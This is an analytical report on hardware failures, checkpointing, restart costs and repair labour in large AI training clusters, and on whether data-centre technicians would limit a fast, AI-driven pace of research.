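Engineers still do much of the remote work of diagnosing faults, but several operators and researchers have started to use large language models for it. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the model reads around 500 lines of the log near the first error message and decides whether the failure came from the infrastructure, the training framework or the user's own script. For an infrastructure failure, it also names the component that is probably at fault. A preset routine then handles the recovery. For a suspected GPU failure, this routine can test the communication between GPUs to confirm the fault, isolate the node, bring in a replacement and restart from the last checkpoint.

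In *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced hardware, the models do more of the investigation. Several AI agents work together on a live cluster, repeatedly gathering and checking evidence. They rely partly on comparing nodes, because healthy nodes in a synchronous run have similar measurements. If the same node stands out several times, the agents name it as the cause. *SIGMA* treats this diagnosis as a hypothesis until feedback from the real system confirms it. The system can also create new detection rules automatically, which could help with the problem that Facebook had with new hardware.

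*ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. The system detects anomalies and suggests where they come from, but engineers still have to confirm the root cause. Its developers are trying out agents that combine these results with past fault patterns and information on how the job is divided among the machines. They report that the agents cut the average diagnosis from tens of minutes to a few minutes, but they call this "preliminary experience", so the figure is rough.

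OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run that produced the new model. According to OpenAI, this work included debugging infrastructure problems and tracking patterns in the training itself. The source is a product announcement, and it gives no figures for how many faults Codex found or how much time it saved. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI uses agents for this work, but not that they do it as well as engineers.

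Faster diagnosis speeds up restarting the run much more than it speeds up a physical repair. If diagnosis takes 30 minutes and the server then waits a day for a technician, cutting the diagnosis to three minutes would bring the server back only about 2% sooner. More accurate diagnosis could make a bigger difference, because technicians would replace fewer healthy parts and spend less time finding faults themselves. An agent might also recognise when a reset would be enough, so that no technician has to come.

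### Who the technicians are

Data-centre technicians connect cables, press power buttons, find faults and upgrade equipment. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that these tasks take up 80% of many workers' days by one count, and that Meta is testing robots for some of them.

The people who repair a cluster often work for a different organisation from the people who train models on it. Nvidia hosted and maintained the cluster that Liu and colleagues used, while the researchers came from universities and the company Petuum. For Lablup's cluster, Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Nvidia was responsible for the hardware, VAST Data provided the storage and Lablup supplied the management software. Anthropic plans to be the main tenant of a data centre in Queensland, Australia, where the operating staff may also work for another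 organisation. An AI company's headcount can therefore leave out most or all of the technicians its research depends on.

Public staffing figures cover whole sites and don't count technicians separately. Information Age cites an analysis by Data Centre Geeks in which AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 people, with one permanent job for every US$33 million of investment. Two very large projects expect more:

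| Site | Planned investment | Jobs implied by the US$33 million ratio | Permanent jobs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | US$50 billion | about 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Western Downs, Queensland | A$32 billion | about 700 | 1,400 |

The ratio is too high for one site and too low for the other, so it is only a rough guide to how many people a new data centre will need. The expected numbers are also uncertain, because they are forecasts and developers have a reason to promise jobs when they want local support. The Western Downs figure covers direct operational roles, and the project's backers expect another 2,100 indirect jobs in the community, including cleaners and gardeners.

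Some of the direct staff at any site will be guards, managers, electricians and cooling technicians, so the number who repair servers is smaller than these totals, perhaps dozens at a typical large site and a few hundred at the largest.

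## How much computing time do failures and repairs cost?

A hardware fault idles every GPU in the run for the minutes it takes to recover the job. The GPUs in the faulty node then stay idle until it returns from repair, which may take days. In a run of 16,384 GPUs, a five-minute stop wastes about 1,370 GPU-hours, about as much as an eight-GPU node would lose in a week of waiting for a technician.

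Operators mostly publish figures for the stops. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that a run spends on useful training, and Google's "goodput" is much the same. The figures below for Llama 3 come from Meta, those for Meta's later job from Salpekar and colleagues, and those for ByteDance from Wan and colleagues. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for models trained on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

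| Training run | Chips | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 GPUs | over 90% |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Gemini 1.0 | fewer TPUs than Gemini 2.5 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |

The companies may count different things as useful. According to Google's report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model, so excluding those steps would lower the figure to about 89%.

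### The checkpoint formula

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does redoing the work lost since the last one. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* describes this trade-off with a short formula for the fraction of time lost:

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

Here *t* is the time between checkpoints, *c* is how long the run pauses to save one, *g* is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of each GPU. The first term is the time spent saving. A five-second save every ten minutes takes up 0.8% of the run. The second term is the time spent repeating lost work. The cluster has *gλ* failures an hour, and each happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the run must repeat *t*/2 of work.

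Checkpointing more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2c/(gλ)), which gives a loss of √(2cgλ).

For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates *c* from the size of a checkpoint. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the training software stores three four-byte numbers for each, or 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write two terabytes a second, so saving takes 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours (a rate taken from Llama 3's interruptions), the best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes. Saving then takes 1.05% of the time and repeating lost work takes another 1.05%, for a total of 2.1%.

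### Restart time

Meta reported only that effective training time was "higher than 90%", so the loss could be almost five times the 2.1% estimate. The main reason for the difference is probably that the formula treats every restart as instant, although Epoch AI describes the 2.1% as time spent on checkpointing and failure recovery. If restarts take *R* hours, they add *gλR* to the loss. For Llama 3, the added loss is 2.7% with five-minute restarts and 8% with fifteen-minute ones.

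Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading a checkpoint alone takes five minutes. At one stage of the training, 128 groups of GPUs each held a copy of the model. If every group reads the full 4,860-gigabyte checkpoint from the same storage, loading takes much longer than saving. Before loading can start, the software has to detect the failure, find the faulty node and bring in a spare.

Meta hasn't published Llama 3's restart times, but its 90% figure sets a rough limit on them. If checkpoints and repeated work took 2.1% of the 54 days, other losses took at most about 102 hours. That is an average of at most about 13 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. On Meta's later job with 32,000 GPUs, the reported 3–5% loss works out to five to eight minutes per interruption, including repeated work.

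These losses grow with the cluster. Using four times as many GPUs doubles the time lost to checkpoints and repeated work but quadruples the time lost to restarts, even if each restart takes no longer than before.

| GPUs | Average time between failures | Checkpoints and repeated work | Five-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.2% | 17% |
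| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 16% | restart outlasts the gap |

Restarts also become slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs over the network took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to prepare data and compile code. Finding replacement GPUs took up to five minutes if the system handed back the whole cluster and requested a new one, though keeping a few spares ready cut this considerably. A full restart at this scale took up to ten minutes. They calculate that a failure every 18 minutes would result in an effective training time of 44%.

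That calculation assumes that failures are evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, some will happen during a restart that is already under way and waste less time, which would raise the figure to about 57%. Neither figure includes the work lost since the last checkpoint. Either way, Meta would be wasting roughly half of the cluster's computing time.

At a million GPUs, ordinary restarts would no longer work, because another failure would interrupt most five-minute restarts. The run would make progress only about 19% of the time (e^(−5/3), the chance of no failure in the previous five minutes), and it would lose some of that progress at the next failure.

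### Does this limit the size of training runs?

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit the scale of AI training. It estimates the cluster size at which saving a checkpoint would take as long as the average time between failures. With Llama 3's 2.5-second checkpoints, that size is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead sends copies of its data to the memory of four others, saving takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. For the larger models that such clusters would train, the estimated limits start at 94 billion GPUs.

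Applying the same test to restarts gives a much lower limit. A five-minute restart takes as long as the average time between failures at 600,000 GPUs, and a ten-minute restart takes as long as the average at 300,000. Copies in GPU memory would also help here, because a replacement node could read its data from a neighbour instead of from shared storage. But they wouldn't reduce the time it takes to reconnect the network or run the first step, which account for much of the delay in Salpekar and colleagues' measurements.

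The conclusion can still be right if most of the cluster doesn't have to restart. Avoiding that restart is a software problem, and Google and Meta have both published ways to deal with it.

### Training around a failed node

The simplest approach is to keep training with fewer chips. Google did this for *Gemini 2.5*, which it trained on groups of TPUs called slices. When a chip fails, the system drops its slice and continues at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovers. The change takes tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole run waits for a replacement. The TPUs weren't computing for 6.6% of the time, about half of it because of these reconfigurations and the rest because of rare cases in which the method failed.

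Meta's method divides the cluster into replicas, each with several thousand GPUs and a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep training. The returning replica copies the latest state from a healthy one. It contributes zeros to the average for one step so that the others don't have to wait, and after that step it has caught up with them.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this once at full scale, with 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas. They deliberately stopped one replica and estimated that the method would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. This assumes that each failure stops everything for three minutes and leaves 11 of the 12 replicas working for another seven. (The printed formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but the result is correct.)

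The 80% figure somewhat overstates the test result. The other replicas stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Counting both stalls lowers the figure to about 72%. Salpekar and colleagues traced a minute and a half of the first stall to a bug and to a feature that smooths power use. They say they have solutions for both causes, which would bring the total stall back to about three minutes, but they had not yet repeated the test.

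Dropping a replica also changes how much data the model trains on in each step, which might harm the model. To check this, Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed up to three replicas at once. The results fluctuated for a while, but the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted training. The researchers acknowledge that a test on 256 GPUs may not predict what happens on 100,000.

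*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, goes further by removing the need to keep all parts of the cluster synchronized. The method splits the cluster into "learners" that each train their own copy of the model on different data. A central program regularly collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are available, combines them with more weight on learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. Learners don't wait for each other, so a failure stops only the learner it hits.

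The researchers ran this on thousands of real chips and simulated the failures of much larger clusters. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, nearly six times Llama 3's rate. At that rate, their cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, about as often as 870,000 GPUs would at Llama 3's rate. The table gives the share of the cluster's capacity that does useful work.

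| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 independent learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a cluster with eight learners handles failures about as well as an ordinary cluster with an eighth of the chips. Models trained this way also performed about as well as normally trained ones. The biggest uncertainty is the recovery time, which the simulation sets at tens of seconds. Meta's test had longer stalls, though it used a different method.

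Another option is to have several nodes do the same work, so that a result survives if one of them fails. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead of this duplication by changing the order in which nodes process their data. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40–50% less time than with traditional duplication. But it still needs two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates, so it makes sense only if failures would otherwise waste more than half of the cluster's computing time. Independent learners appear to avoid most of that waste with less extra computation.

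Copies of a finished model, such as automated researchers, are easier to restart than a training run. A failure stops only the chips that run one copy or group of copies, and there is no training progress to lose. *ReviveMoE* describes a Huawei system that cut recovery time from 83 seconds to 10, mainly by not reloading parts of the model that were still loaded on other chips.

### The cost of physical repair

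None of these methods repairs the broken node. The share of time a node spends out of service is its repair time divided by its working time plus its repair time, as in *LUMION* (2025), a paper on recovering from faults in TPU clusters. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a node with eight GPUs works for 260 days between failures. If each repair takes a day, the node is out of service 0.38% of the time.

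For short repairs, the loss is the failure rate times the repair time, or about 0.38% of nodes for each day of repair time. The loss is 1.9% for five-day repairs and, using the full calculation, 10% for thirty-day repairs. Unlike the loss from restarts, these percentages don't depend on the size of the cluster, because ten times as many nodes have ten times as many failures.

Epoch AI estimates the effect of failures on a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 nodes. With 20 failures an hour and a day to replace each node, 480 nodes are missing at any time, so the operator needs about that many spares. Epoch AI puts this at 0.3% of the cluster, but it is 0.38%. Epoch AI also claims that performance would fall by less than 1% even if replacement took "several days" because people had to do it by hand. On its own figures, the loss reaches 1% when replacement takes about 2.6 days. The rounding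 may explain the mistake, since three days at 0.3% would come to 0.9%.

The error matters little for the argument about scaling, because about 98% of the nodes would be working even with five-day repairs. But the other 2% of this cluster is nearly 19,000 GPUs, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.

All these figures assume that every interruption takes a node out for repair, which overstates the loss because some interruptions need no repair. *ReviveMoE* cites a rate of hardware failures in 2–5% of nodes a month. At that rate, each day of repair time per failure reduces computing time by only 0.07–0.17%, so repairs could take six to fifteen days before the loss reached 1%.

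An operator also needs more spares than the average number of broken nodes, because failures sometimes come in quick succession. A cluster of Llama 3's size with one-day repairs would have about eight nodes out on average. It would need about 16 spares, or 0.8% of its nodes, to cover nearly all the random variation. The million-GPU cluster would need about 550, or 0.44%, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a larger cluster. Epoch AI suggests giving spares low-priority work that can stop at any moment, so that they don't sit idle.

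### How long do repairs take?

Good data on repair times for training clusters are hard to find. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assume three or five days for a hardware failure and three hours for a software failure. Several of them work at Nvidia, so they probably know roughly what is typical, but they call their hardware figures "perhaps on the low-side" for parts in high demand.

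*TENT* (2026), which concerns systems that run finished models, reports a much shorter repair time. A large financial technology company averaged 382 failures a month, with a mean repair time of 160 minutes. Most of the failures were GPU errors, which usually meant replacing the node, so the 160 minutes may measure how long it took to put a working node in place. The broken node could have been out of service for much longer.

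If a broken eight-GPU node actually returned after 160 minutes, a cluster would lose about 0.04% of its computing time to repairs. If repairs took five days, the loss would be almost fifty times as large, but still less than Llama 3 would have lost to five-minute restarts.

### Why large racks magnify each loss

Failures waste much more computing time when a single fault takes many GPUs out of use. The 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's newer racks can share the calculations within each layer of a model, a technique called tensor parallelism. The GPUs must exchange partial results at every layer, which works well only over very fast connections. Larger groups can make big runs considerably more efficient. In one comparison by Arfeen and colleagues, using 32,000 GPUs, each GPU did over a quarter more work in groups of 32 than in groups of eight.

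But one failed GPU can make its whole group unusable. If a training job runs on 32,768 GPUs in groups of 64, and 0.1% of them (33 GPUs) fail in different groups, the job loses 33 of its 512 groups, or more than 6% of the cluster. Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days with Llama 3's failure rate and found that, 81% of the time, more than 0.1% of GPUs were out of service. Keeping the job at full size would take about 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6% of the number in use.

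The table applies the earlier calculation to different units of repair, again with one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

| Repair time | 4-GPU tray | 8-GPU node | Whole 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 minutes | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 3 days | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 days | 1.0% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 30 days | 5.4% | 10% | 51% |

The last column is a worst case, since operators wouldn't leave 71 working GPUs idle for a month. Arfeen and colleagues propose software that lets a group of 64 GPUs continue with 62 or 63 and gives it less data to process. In their simulations, this limited the loss to 3% even with many failures. Giving the remaining GPUs extra power so that they keep up with the other groups reduced the loss to below 1%. The extra power would require racks with better power supply and cooling.

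Google's solution is to make the connections between groups of chips adjustable. Its TPUs come in "cubes" of 64 chips, and each cube fits in one rack. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the cubes, so software can replace a faulty cube with any other in the system without anyone touching a cable. When Google trained its first Gemini models, it kept a few cubes as spares and for rolling maintenance, according to *Gemini* (2023). Its newest training system, Ironwood, has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 cubes and leave 16 spare, which is 11% of the system.

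At Llama 3's failure rate, which may not apply to TPUs, those 16 cubes would cover the average number of failures if repairs took no more than about four days. Jouppi and colleagues say that without the optical switches, each four-TPU server would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run well. To achieve that at the same failure rate, technicians would have to finish the average repair within about 12 hours. The switches therefore let Google tolerate much slower repairs, but they require extra hardware.

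### Shared causes, new machines and missing parts

The calculations so far assume that nodes fail independently and at a constant rate. A power cut, a fire or a cooling fault can disable hundreds of nodes at once, and Epoch AI explicitly excludes such events. In the million-GPU cluster, a fault that disabled 1,000 nodes would use up all 550 spares. A job that needs a fixed number of nodes would then have to wait for repairs, while a job that can continue on fewer nodes would lose less than 1% of its speed. The fault might also erase copies of the model held in neighbouring GPUs' memory, so operators still need checkpoints in separate storage.

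New machines often fail more than the Llama 3 rate suggests, and Epoch AI says it chose Meta's data because they come from a more stable phase. On Meta's clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, a failure every 18 minutes is one per 30,000 GPU-hours. If every failure led to a repair, each day of repair time would keep 0.64% of the nodes out of service, and five-day repairs would keep out about 3%. A company that keeps expanding its clusters with the latest chips may never fully reach the stable phase.

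A shortage of parts could lose more computing time than either of these. A technician may need only an hour to swap a GPU, but if the replacement takes a month to arrive, the node is out for a month. Spare parts in the data centre prevent this only until they run out. Even in the 30-day case, the loss would level off at about 10% of ordinary nodes, because repaired machines would eventually return as fast as others failed. Without repairs, the loss would keep growing.

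## Would technicians hold back research that runs much faster than today's?

When machines do most of a job very quickly, the parts that still need people take up nearly all the remaining time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which originally described programs running on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people share with AI agents. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *N* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

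S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 95 days' worth of it. At 100 times human speed, AI finishes its part in 0.95 days, but the human part still takes five days. The whole project then takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 20 times faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a bottleneck of this kind. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude writes most of it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it.

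Economists call such tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that economic growth can't accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of them. In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in key sectors of the US economy, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, machines' productivity relative to workers' doubles about every 23 years, and the tasks left to people increasingly limit total output.

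### Repair as a permanent weak link

Amdahl's law is quite pessimistic, because it assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this assumption. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, a human team of size *L* can produce at most

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

however much AI labour it has. Here σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. At σ = 0 it can't, and the limit is the same as Amdahl's, or 20 times the human team's output when AI can do 95% of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 2,200 times.

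In this model AI never learns to do every task, but a software intelligence explosion is still possible if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. One occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. But better software can't replug a cable, so if repair is one of the research tasks, the human share can never fall below repair's share. The limit on research speed then eventually stops rising, and progress slows. With repair at 1% of tasks and σ = 0, research could never run more than 100 times faster.

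In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Hands-on repair is an obvious candidate, at least until robots can do it.

### Failures per hour and per unit of progress

The argument depends on the human task growing with the amount of research. Code review grows this way if a person has to check every change. But the number of parts that need repair depends on how long the cluster runs, regardless of how many ideas it tests in that time.

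The table compares the two for a cluster the size of Llama 3's, which had roughly eight unexpected interruptions a day. The figure of 100 code reviews a day is an illustrative assumption.

| | Today's pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per day | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Interruptions per year's worth of today's progress | 2,800 | 280 | 28 |
| Code reviews per day | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

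A company that sped up its research tenfold on the same machines would need ten times as many reviewers but no additional technicians. Technicians maintain the computing that the AI researchers and their experiments share, and individual experiments don't wait for a technician's approval or attention. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments, but it treats the computing that runs the AI researchers as a fixed stock, separate from the research tasks. Ordinary repairs maintain that stock, so they aren't research tasks and the 1% floor doesn't apply to them.

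The same reasoning applies to a single experiment. At Llama 3's failure rate, a ten-day run on 1,000 GPUs has 4.7 interruptions on average. If better software produces the same result in one day, the average falls to 0.47. Some one-day runs will still have to wait a day for a repair, which doubles their length, but a smaller proportion of runs will be interrupted.

If research ran ten times faster than today, a one-day stoppage would lose ten days' worth of progress at today's pace. The percentage loss would stay the same, because the cluster would still be down for the same share of its running time. The larger absolute loss would mostly give the company a stronger reason to pay for night shifts and spare nodes.

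AI researchers might also leave fewer machines idle, for instance at night. If GPUs were busy 60% of the time before and 95% afterwards, failures caused by use would rise by 58%. There would then be little room for a further increase, because the GPUs would already be busy almost all the time.

### When faster research would need more hands

Some hands-on work could grow with the number of research ideas, and recabling is the clearest example. How software splits a model across thousands of GPUs determines which GPUs exchange the most data. A network laid out for one pattern may be slow for another, so a new training method might work best with different cabling.

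Amdahl's law fits this case well. Suppose a year's worth of today's progress takes 365 days of research plus one recabling job that stops the whole cluster for two days. If the research becomes 100 times faster but the recabling doesn't, the total falls from 367 days to 5.65, only 65 times faster. However fast the AI works, the two days of recabling limit the overall speedup to about 180 times.

AI researchers could avoid much of this work. They could place the parts of a model that communicate most on GPUs that already have fast connections, rearrange the links between racks with optical switches like Google's, or accept a somewhat slower network. Technicians could also recable one part of the cluster while the rest keeps running. At 100 times today's speed, a two-day stop would lose as much progress as research now makes in 200 days, so only a very good idea would justify one.

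New software might also run the chips harder, and the extra heat could raise the failure rate and expose hidden defects. If the rate doubled, a cluster like Llama 3's would have 16 interruptions a day instead of eight. The increase would be limited, though, because chips have power limits and slow down when they overheat.

Even a limited increase in repairs could cause trouble if there were too few technicians. If they could handle four repairs a day and the number needed rose from three to six, the backlog would grow by two nodes a day. After a month, about 3% of the cluster's 2,048 nodes would be waiting for repair. The backlog would keep growing unless the company hired more people or reduced the power to the chips.

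Faults that someone has to inspect in person fall between repair and recabling. Like other hardware faults, they increase with hours of operation, but software changes can make them harder to diagnose. Facebook's automatic diagnoses, for example, were less reliable with new hardware and software. If AI rewrote the training software ten times as often, the rules for recognising faults would go out of date faster. AI could probably rewrite most of those rules as well, leaving technicians with the faults that can only be located by swapping parts one at a time.

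Forethought's assumption of constant hardware excludes some of these kinds of work:

| Work | What makes it grow | Possible with constant hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing failed parts | Hours of operation | Yes, and necessary to keep the hardware constant |
| Repairing damage from hotter chips | Power and temperature | Yes |
| Finding faults by inspection | Hours of operation and changes in software | Yes |
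| Moving existing cables | Ideas that need a different layout | Yes |
| Adding switches for a new layout | Ideas that need a different layout | No |
| Installing new servers | Growth in hardware | No |

Recabling with existing parts is therefore the main way technicians could hold back research under Forethought's assumption. Its effect depends on how often a better algorithm requires different wiring, which is probably seldom.

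### If the hardware grows

If the amount of hardware kept growing after AI took over the research, as Forethought expects, repair work would grow with it. If hardware failed in 2–5% of nodes a month, as at IBM, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need at most about 250 to 625 repairs a month, and one of a million GPUs would need ten times as many. At two hours per repair, which is only a guess, the larger cluster would need roughly 30 to 80 full-time technicians.

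Installing a cluster takes much more labour than repairing it. If each GPU has its own link, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 100,000 links between its servers and the nearest switches. Connecting and testing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about 100 technicians working for a month. Repairs to the same cluster would occupy between three and eight technicians. New machines need more repairs, so a company that keeps expanding needs extra repair staff as well as installers.

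A rapidly growing fleet could therefore run short of workers, and data-centre operators already report a shortage. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Skills gaps were most common in electrical work and in junior and mid-level operations, each reported by 38% of operators. According to the survey, large AI sites make the problem worse because they need more staff for major projects and new skills for handling the heat from tightly packed equipment.

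The survey covers data centres of all kinds, and most respondents don't run anything like a training cluster. Only 24% had any racks that draw 30 kilowatts or more, the survey's threshold for high density. The figures also don't show how many jobs stayed vacant or whether repairs took longer as a result.

A separate staffing survey by Uptime Institute (2025), the research firm that also publishes the global survey, found that junior facilities employees were in the shortest supply and had the highest turnover. Many of them maintain power and cooling and never repair servers, but a cooling fault can stop a cluster just as a broken GPU can.

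Training new technicians may be easier than training new AI researchers. Equinix's *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026) describes a coalition that the data-centre operator's foundation set up with Generation, a non-profit that trains unemployed young people. The coalition's first programme, in Brazil, is for entry-level workers. Equinix says the shortage is too big for one company to solve. But an AI company with a valuable cluster could outbid other employers for technicians. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 28% of operators had lost staff to competitors.

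When one company outbids another for technicians, the industry as a whole is still short of them. Data-centre construction, which has to happen before there is a cluster to repair, also has a labour shortage. ThinkSet Magazine's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) reports that a lack of electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling technicians is delaying data-centre projects in the United States.

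Technicians are unlikely to be the slowest part of an expansion. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They don't give a separate figure for installing and testing the servers. On the rough estimate above, 100 technicians could connect those 100,000 links in a month, and doubling that workforce would save about two weeks of a project that takes years.

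### Computing power for experiments

Researchers who study a software intelligence explosion worry much more about another physical limit, the computing power available for experiments, than about technicians' work. AI could produce a huge number of ideas and still have to wait for computers to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for limited computing power. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing, which gives an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can replace computing power well enough for research to keep speeding up on fixed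 hardware, while below 1 the hardware limits research effort, however many researchers there are.

The two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, the elasticity was 2.58, so a 1% rise in relative wages went with 2.58% more computing power per employee. That result suggests that limited hardware need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to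 find as algorithms get better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too rough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training each year. They say the baseline result held up in all their robustness checks, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, below the critical value. Their headcounts also don't separate researchers from operations staff, so they may count technicians on a company's payroll as research labour, and they leave out technicians who work for a contractor.

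Technicians matter because they affect how much computing power is available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible bottlenecks as human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. It does not list hands-on work separately, but a broken node can reduce the computing power available for any of those three uses.

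The effect is nearly the same size in either of Whitfill and Wu's versions. Five-day repairs would keep about 2% of ordinary eight-GPU nodes out of service. If AI does nearly all the research, its workforce and its computing power for experiments both shrink by 2%, so research effort falls by 2% in both versions and progress slows by at most 2%. In Forethought's toy model, where infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, a constant 2% loss would add about five days.

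A constant loss also can't turn an acceleration into a slowdown in these models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, as in Tadepalli's, whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly research improves AI and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The size of the hardware stock doesn't affect this, as long as it stays fixed.

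## How long would a cluster last if nobody repaired it?

If the technicians left, each permanent fault would make the cluster smaller, so its lifetime would depend mainly on how many faults are permanent.

As a worst case, suppose that every interruption like those in Llama 3's training destroyed an eight-GPU node. At Epoch AI's rounded rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a node would last 260 days on average, and the share of nodes still working after *t* days would be e^(−*t*/260). After 54 days, the period Meta's record covers, 19% of the nodes would be gone. Half would be gone after about 180 days and three quarters after a year. The decline would slow only because fewer nodes would be left to fail.

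### How many faults are permanent?

This scenario is much too pessimistic about ordinary faults. Software bugs caused some of the interruptions in Llama 3's training, and a reset clears many hardware errors. On IBM's Vela cluster, the most frequent problem was a slowdown in the PCIe connections inside a server. Resetting the device fixed at least 95% of these cases, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

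IBM's server crash rate is a better guide to permanent losses. Over two years, hardware failures crashed about 2% of Vela's servers a month on average, and 5% in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* cites this as 2–5% of nodes a month, which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range. The most common cause was a failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by faults in NVLink. In most of these cases the vendor had to repair or replace the system. IBM's own staff could replace faulty memory modules, which was quicker.

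The table shows what would happen if none of the crashed servers came back. It includes the time until 10% are gone because IBM keeps about 10% of its nodes as a buffer, so that a job can always restart at full size.

| Assumption | 10% of nodes gone | Half gone | Lost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's average rate | 5 months | 2.9 years | 22% |
| IBM's worst rate, every month | 2 months | 13.5 months | 46% |
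| Every Llama 3 interruption destroys a node | 27 days | 6 months | 75% |

The true figure for a modern cluster is probably somewhat worse than IBM's average. IBM puts hardware failures that don't crash the server, such as a dead GPU, corrupted memory or a failed network port, in a separate category and gives no rate for them. Vela also used A100s, and newer chips may fail more often.

On the other hand, if one GPU in a server dies, the other seven could still run copies of an AI researcher, even if a synchronous training run had to leave that server out. A single faulty server can slow an entire synchronous run. In one IBM job on 96 nodes, a faulty power card made one node cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, and the job ran almost three times slower. Engineers restored full speed by removing the node from the job.

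### Power and cooling

So far, each failure has removed one node, but a failed pump, transformer, main switch or cooling loop can stop every node in a hall.

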